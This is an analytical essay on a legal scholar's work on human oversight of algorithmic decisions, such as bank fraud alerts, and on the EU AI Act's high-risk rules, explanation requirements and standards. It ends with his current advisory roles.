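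Maxwell sets three conditions for effective human control. The person must know how the algorithm works and where its limits are, must actually think about the decision in its context, and must have the authority and the practical means to change it. It is hard to find one employee who meets all three. An experienced fraud analyst, for example, may understand customers well but know little about the model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role usually goes either to experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is right, or to oversight specialists trained in how AI fails.

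### Why adding a person can make things worse

Maxwell's list of obstacles includes confusion over who does what, a lack of information beyond what the machine had, and explanations that can both help and hinder, as in the insurance study. The most interesting is what he calls the performance paradox. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it is accurate, but that accuracy makes the reviewer less necessary and less attentive.

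A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose the bank's system sorts 1,000 alerts into fraud and false alarms and is right about 800. An analyst reviews them all, corrects 60% of the system's mistakes and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct results. The analyst fixes 120 mistakes and adds 40, so the total falls from 200 to 120. Now suppose a better system is right about 960. The same analyst fixes 24 mistakes and adds 48, and the total rises from 40 to 64. If *p* is the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the analyst corrects and *w* the share of its correct results that the analyst reverses, review reduces mistakes only when

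*c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*, that is, when *p* < *c*/(*c* + *w*).

With these figures the limit is about 92%. If complacency halves the share of mistakes the analyst corrects, the limit drops to about 86%.

Thomas Baudel of IBM France presented thresholds for fraud alerts at the same seminar. According to Télécom Paris, IBM found that an algorithm that performed below 70% was not worth using, and that human intervention made the results worse when performance was above 80%. Those figures surely depend on the task and the staff, so another bank could not simply adopt them. Counting mistakes also gives a missed fraud the same weight as a wrongly blocked payment.

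There is good recent evidence that reviewers defer to machines. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether the clinicians made more errors with the AI than without it.

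Maxwell's obstacles mostly concern excessive trust, but CNIL's *Believing or doubting* points out that studies find people rejecting algorithms as well as deferring to them, and that both habits produce errors. In the arithmetic above, distrust appears as a higher *w*. A bank that made its analysts less complacent by making them suspicious of everything could easily get worse results.

### What the person is for

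An accurate system would not by itself justify dismissing the bank's analysts, because detecting errors is only one of the three purposes Maxwell gives for human control. The second is a fair procedure, which includes the chance to take part in a decision about oneself and to be judged by another human being. The third is responsibility, meaning that someone must be able to justify the decision and answer for it. Maxwell accepts that human control can make decisions worse overall, but still thinks it is sometimes essential for human dignity. He calls the values at stake "process values", a term he borrows from the legal scholar Robert Summers.

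His first recommendation is therefore to separate the purposes and to design and measure the control differently for each. Reading a thousand alerts a day serves none of them particularly well. To detect errors, the bank could give analysts the cases where the system is least confident, along with information the system lacks, such as the customer's answer to a phone call. It would then measure how many mistakes the analysts correct and how many they introduce. For fairness, the customer needs to reach someone who will listen and has the power to release the payment, and the bank might measure how long this takes. Responsibility requires a named person and a record of the reasons.

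The scheme also shows a difference between ordinary fraud and money laundering. Customers notice when the bank blocks a payment and can complain, but they may never know that it has reported them to Tracfin. If they don't know, they can't challenge the report, so the fairness of the procedure depends entirely on the staff who decide whether to make it. This helps explain why Maxwell told Carnot TSN that humans would always have to make these decisions, because a report can have serious consequences for the person concerned.

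He also recommends separating tasks between people and machines, and between the teams that do the checking. Research on fraud has moved in this direction. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) studies a policy for routing some cases to automatic resolution and others to human review, and cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the hours of financial crime teams. The case for selective review is strong, but it weakens Maxwell's claim that humans must always decide. Automatically closing a false alert harms nobody, but if the alert is real, a crime gets through without any human having looked at it, which is hard to defend if the purpose of human review is responsibility. A bank could reasonably automate closures, audit a sample of them and have a person handle every report to Tracfin.

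The last recommendation is to test the human and the machine together, using measures suited to each purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar on human oversight, supports this. It treats oversight as one safety layer among others, unable to address every risk, and expects it to reduce both the AI's risks and those that human intervention introduces.

Such tests are still easy to skip. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that a bank uses to find money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts. A model scores each account, a second tool identifies the ten features that contributed most to the score, and a language model turns them into a short narrative for the analyst. The share of alerts that proved justified rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, while monthly alerts increased from 211 to 302.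 Analysts found the narratives less tiring than charts.

That is an impressive gain, and it counts against general pessimism about AI in this field. But the bank replaced its rules and its explanations at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the yield what the narratives contributed. Analysts who had stopped checking would also spend less effort. If the analysts who read the narratives also decide which alerts were justified, misplaced trust would raise the yield. The robo-advisor study suggests testing this by giving the analysts some wrong alerts, each with a fluent justification, and counting how many they reject.

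## The EU AI Act, public advice and present roles, 2022 to 2026

While Maxwell was studying explanations and human control, the EU was writing a law that would require both. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others nearly untouched. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, document their work and make human oversight possible before they can sell them in Europe.

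In April 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, CERRE interviewed Maxwell about it. He called the proposal ambitious but said he expected trouble with the list of high-risk uses, the definition of AI, the use of safety certificates for human rights, and the overlap with the GDPR.

Most of the rules he discussed have yet to take effect. ISW Legal's *The EU AI Act enters into force* (2024) gave August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk duties. But on 7 May 2026 the EU institutions provisionally agreed on a first set of amendments, according to AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

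### The list and the definition

Maxwell said that any list of high-risk uses would leave some out, and that even regular updates would come late. The final Act kept the list, in Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses within the eight areas the annex already names, such as employment and education, but adding a new area requires new legislation.

The annex has a gap for the systems Maxwell knew best. It covers credit scoring but expressly excludes financial fraud detection, and it does not mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. A bank's system for blocking suspicious payments will therefore generally fall outside the Act's human oversight requirement, even if the customer badly needs the money.

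The Commission published draft guidelines on the list on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which Maxwell did not write, notes that an update or a new use can move a system into the high-risk category after its sale, and that the company responsible for the change may not be the one that built the system. Maxwell had not mentioned this difficulty in the interview.

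His second worry has mostly gone away. The draft defined AI broadly enough to include decision trees with hand-written rules and decades-old statistical methods, which he called "Good Old Fashioned AI". The final definition depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and a recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A bank's fixed monitoring scenarios would fall outside the Act, while a model that learns to recognise abnormal behaviour would count as AI. It is still unclear whether some older expert systems count, and the 2026 draft guidelines address the question again, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The definition has applied since February 2025, so the postponement doesn't affect it.

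### Two laws, two impact assessments

The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, and the draft Act required a risk assessment for high-risk AI. Maxwell complained that the two texts defined high risk differently and operated in "separate silos". He proposed that anything high-risk under the GDPR should also be high-risk under the Act if it involved AI, and that the GDPR assessment should feed into the Act's risk assessment.

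The EU probably had good reason not to adopt the first proposal. The GDPR largely leaves organisations to judge whether their own processing is high-risk, so companies would have lost the main advantage of a list, being able to look up their duties. The drawback is that the list misses some cases the proposal would have covered, such as the bank's monitoring, which would ordinarily call for a GDPR assessment but is not high-risk under the Act.

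The second proposal has a timing problem because a provider assesses an AI system before selling it, while the GDPR assessment is usually done later by the customer who uses it. Under the final Act, the customer instead uses the provider's instructions when assessing the effects on personal data.

Article 27 then requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If the GDPR assessment already covers a point, the new one need only complement it. This comes close to what Maxwell wanted, though for fewer organisations and not before December 2027. However, a study for the European Parliament still found the assessments under the two laws redundant and recommended mutual recognition, as DWF (2025) reported.

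In June 2024 Maxwell returned to the theme of silos with Clarisse Girot and Karine Perset in *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, an OECD post about a new OECD report. This time the silos separated specialists in AI policy from specialists in privacy, who use words such as fairness and transparency differently, leaving developers unsure how to comply with both sets of rules. The post also describes cases where AI fits privacy law badly. It may be impossible to tell people in advance how a model will use their data, and hard to correct or delete the data afterwards. The post proposes mild remedies: regular contact between the two groups, joint risk management, international cooperation, and technologies that protect privacy. Because it summarises work by several groups of officials and experts, it is weaker evidence of Maxwell's own views than the interview.

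Bias testing is an example of the problem. A developer may need to know candidates' ethnicity to find out whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the GDPR normally forbids the developer to process that data. Article 10 of the final Act partly resolves this conflict by allowing such processing for high-risk systems when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

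On 1 July 2024 Maxwell published a French article on how to make the GDPR and the AI Act fully compatible, according to Télécom Paris. The title of an undated talk, listed by CNRS, calls them "deux visions de la régulation de l'IA en tension", two visions of AI regulation in tension. The description is fair, because the GDPR gives people rights against whoever handles their data, while the Act mostly regulates a product before anyone uses it. France's regulator, CNIL, instead discussed how the two laws "complement each other" in *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024), published eleven days after Maxwell's article.

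### Explanations for a particular reader

Maxwell gave his fullest advice on the draft in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, which CERRE published in July 2023 (XAI is short for explainable AI). He wrote it with Bruno Dumas, a computer scientist at the University of Namur who studies how people interact with machines.

They found that the draft required plenty of information about how a system works as a whole but never mentioned explanations of individual results, which the people overseeing the system would need to interpret its output. Other EU texts already required something similar, in different terms. The GDPR uses "meaningful information about the logic involved", the rules for online platforms use "main parameters", and the draft directive on platform workers used "reasons".

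Maxwell and Dumas wanted the Commission to issue one set of guidelines for all these laws. The guidelines would prescribe a method for arriving at an explanation and leave the technique open. The designer first asks who will receive the explanation and what that person will use it for. For software that flags possible terrorist content on a social network, with a human operator who acts on the alerts, they reused the distinction between global and local explanations that Maxwell and his colleagues had drawn in 2020:

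| Purpose | Data scientists | Human operator | Person affected | Regulator or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the system's performance | Global and local | Global and local | – | Global and local |
| Evaluate a single result | – | Local | – | Local |
| Reduce the imbalance of information | – | – | Global | – |
| Contest a decision | – | – | Global and local | Global and local |

If the police ran such a system, the transparency of public administration would become a fifth purpose, and citizens and judges would need both kinds of explanation for it.

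The designer then considers the circumstances, especially how much time the reader has, and tests the explanation on real users. Maxwell and Dumas thought that four or five users might sometimes be enough. No explanation would suit everyone, so the designer should aim for one that worked for most people. A company that followed the method and recorded its choices could show a regulator that it had acted diligently, though the courts would still make the final decision. They also asked regulators to give weight to such tests instead of judging an explanation by imagining themselves in the user's place.

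This last request is sensible, because a data protection lawyer is a poor substitute for an ordinary customer. But the testing needs more care than the report suggests. Its list of measures includes users' satisfaction and trust, although Maxwell's own robo-advisor experiment had shown a month earlier that trust can be misplaced. A test with five users can show that a screen is confusing, but it is unlikely to show that the screen makes people too trusting.

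Companies also had an interest in the proposal, because a recognised method would make their explanations easier to defend. Uber was among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, along with three public bodies, including the British regulator Ofcom. CERRE states that the members are not responsible for the report's contents. The report takes a demanding view of the GDPR, arguing that it already entitles people to an explanation of the individual decision, and does not read like a company brief.

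The EU's Court of Justice has since largely confirmed that reading. In February 2025, it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person refused credit because of an automated score can learn how the system used their data to reach that result. An explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but a complicated formula is not.

The final Act also came closer to what Maxwell and Dumas had asked for. Article 86 lets people ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the role that a listed high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects on them. It provides no method for deciding what is meaningful, although that was Maxwell and Dumas's main request. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

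### Can a standard certify fundamental rights?

In 2022 Maxwell called the Act's use of the CE mark "an attractive idea" but wondered how it would deal with human rights. Manufacturers use the mark to declare that products such as refrigerators and medical devices meet EU rules. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Maxwell and Mélanie Gornet, a doctoral student at Télécom Paris, argued that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights in this way.

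The Act sets broad requirements for providers, such as managing risks and using suitable data. The Commission asks European standards organisations to turn these into detailed technical standards. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to have met the legal requirements they cover, and in many cases it can check its own system and affix the mark without an outside inspector. The standards are voluntary in theory, but Gornet and Maxwell regard them as almost compulsory because any other route is so much more expensive.

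Private associations write these standards, and private bodies carry out most of the outside inspections that remain. Experts join through national organisations, and their employers pay the fees. Industry is the largest group in ISO, the international standards body. International standards often become European ones. About 33% of the publications of CEN, the general European standards body, come from ISO, and 73% of those of CENELEC, its electrical counterpart, come from the IEC. Relying on these private bodies brings in technical knowledge that officials lack, but it also gives companies considerable influence over rules that will apply to them.

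The central objection would remain even if the committees were perfectly representative. An airport gate might wrongly reject 1% of light-skinned travellers and 3% of dark-skinned ones. A standard can specify how to measure the difference and how many faces to test. But whether the difference is unlawful discrimination depends on facts such as whether a rejected traveller waits a minute for an officer or misses a flight, and whether a better gate was available. According to the Operational AI Ethics site, only a judge can decide whether the remaining bias in facial recognition is acceptable.

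The contrast between safety and rights is less sharp than Gornet and Maxwell make it. Safety standards contain value judgements too, since someone has to decide how many burns per million toasters are tolerable, and judges can find a product defective despite its CE mark. But averages are more useful for judging whether toasters are safe than whether a system is just. A person who has suffered discrimination has a claim even if the system treats nearly everyone else well, and no test before sale can anticipate each such case. The practical danger is that buyers and officials will take the mark as proof that a system respects rights, when it shows only that the provider followed the prescribed steps.

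Gornet and Maxwell still think standards can help spread good practice. This is consistent with Maxwell's 2022 suggestion that the Act require companies' risk assessments to address each principle in the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, such as fairness and transparency. Requiring a company to consider fairness demands much less than certifying that it has been fair. The European Parliament tried to write such principles into the Act as general rules, but the final text only recalls them in its preamble.

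The Act kept the CE mark for high-risk systems. Standards, the part of the scheme that Maxwell doubted most, have also delayed the rest. The Commission proposed the postponement partly because they were unfinished.

### Public services and the United States

Public bodies can harm rights on a large scale, and people can rarely switch to another provider. In *The Conversation* in February 2025, Maxwell called for trustworthy AI in public services through what Télécom Paris summarises as a genuine risk management policy. His focus had shifted from how the Act was drafted to how organisations apply it. Until the rights assessment becomes compulsory, any administration that adopts such a policy will do so voluntarily.

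He also published *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the United States* that year, in a special issue of the French journal *Action publique*. Cairn, a French journal platform, lists an earlier article of his, from 2023, on COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and on ProPublica, the news organisation that accused the software of racial bias.

### Positions in 2026

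Maxwell's advisory roles are spread across a regulator, a company it partly regulates, a research institute and a think tank.

| Role | Dates of the sources |
|---|---|
| Research fellow, CERRE | April 2022, July 2023, September 2026 |
| Member, Data and AI Ethics Council of Orange, the telecoms operator | July 2023, September 2026 |
| Member, Scientific Advisory Board of ARCOM, the French regulator of broadcasting and online platforms | July 2023, September 2026 |
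| Member, Ethics Board of the Paris Institute for Advanced Study | July 2023, September 2026 |
| Contributor to European standards on trustworthy AI | July 2023, September 2026 |

CERRE's online biography of Maxwell in September 2026 was identical to the one in the 2023 report, so some of the roles may have ended without anyone updating the page.

CERRE also repeats a mistake by placing his standards work in "ISO/IEC JTC21/WG 4". JTC 21 is a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, while ISO and the IEC have their own AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42. Gornet and Maxwell give the correct name, CEN-CLC JTC 21/WG 4, and describe it as the working group on foundational and societal aspects of AI. Its projects include standards on AI-enhanced nudging and on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which the Commission had requested.

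Sources also give him different titles at Télécom Paris. The school's staff page listed him as "currently Director of Law and Technology Studies" in March 2026, and Polytechnique Insights still listed him as a director in December. Institut Polytechnique de Paris listed him as professor of law in March, as did his OECD profile in December. He can hold both titles, since one is an academic rank and the other a post within the school. He is certainly still a professor. He is probably still a director too, although the staff page took its biography from other websites and may be out of date.

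The French Academy of Technologies, which advises the public and the government on technology, also calls him a professor. It elected him in December 2025 as one of 18 new members, in an assembly of 389. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* lists his field as the regulation, governance and ethics of digital technology, and his is the only field among the 18 that mentions regulation. The other new members include Joëlle Barral, who directs AI research at Google DeepMind, and Patrick Pérez, who heads the French AI laboratory Kyutai.

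His sponsor was Nicolas Curien, with whom he had written the net neutrality book almost fifteen years earlier. The former astronaut Claudie Haigneré closed the induction ceremony in March 2026 with a tribute to Sophie Adenot, who was then in orbit.
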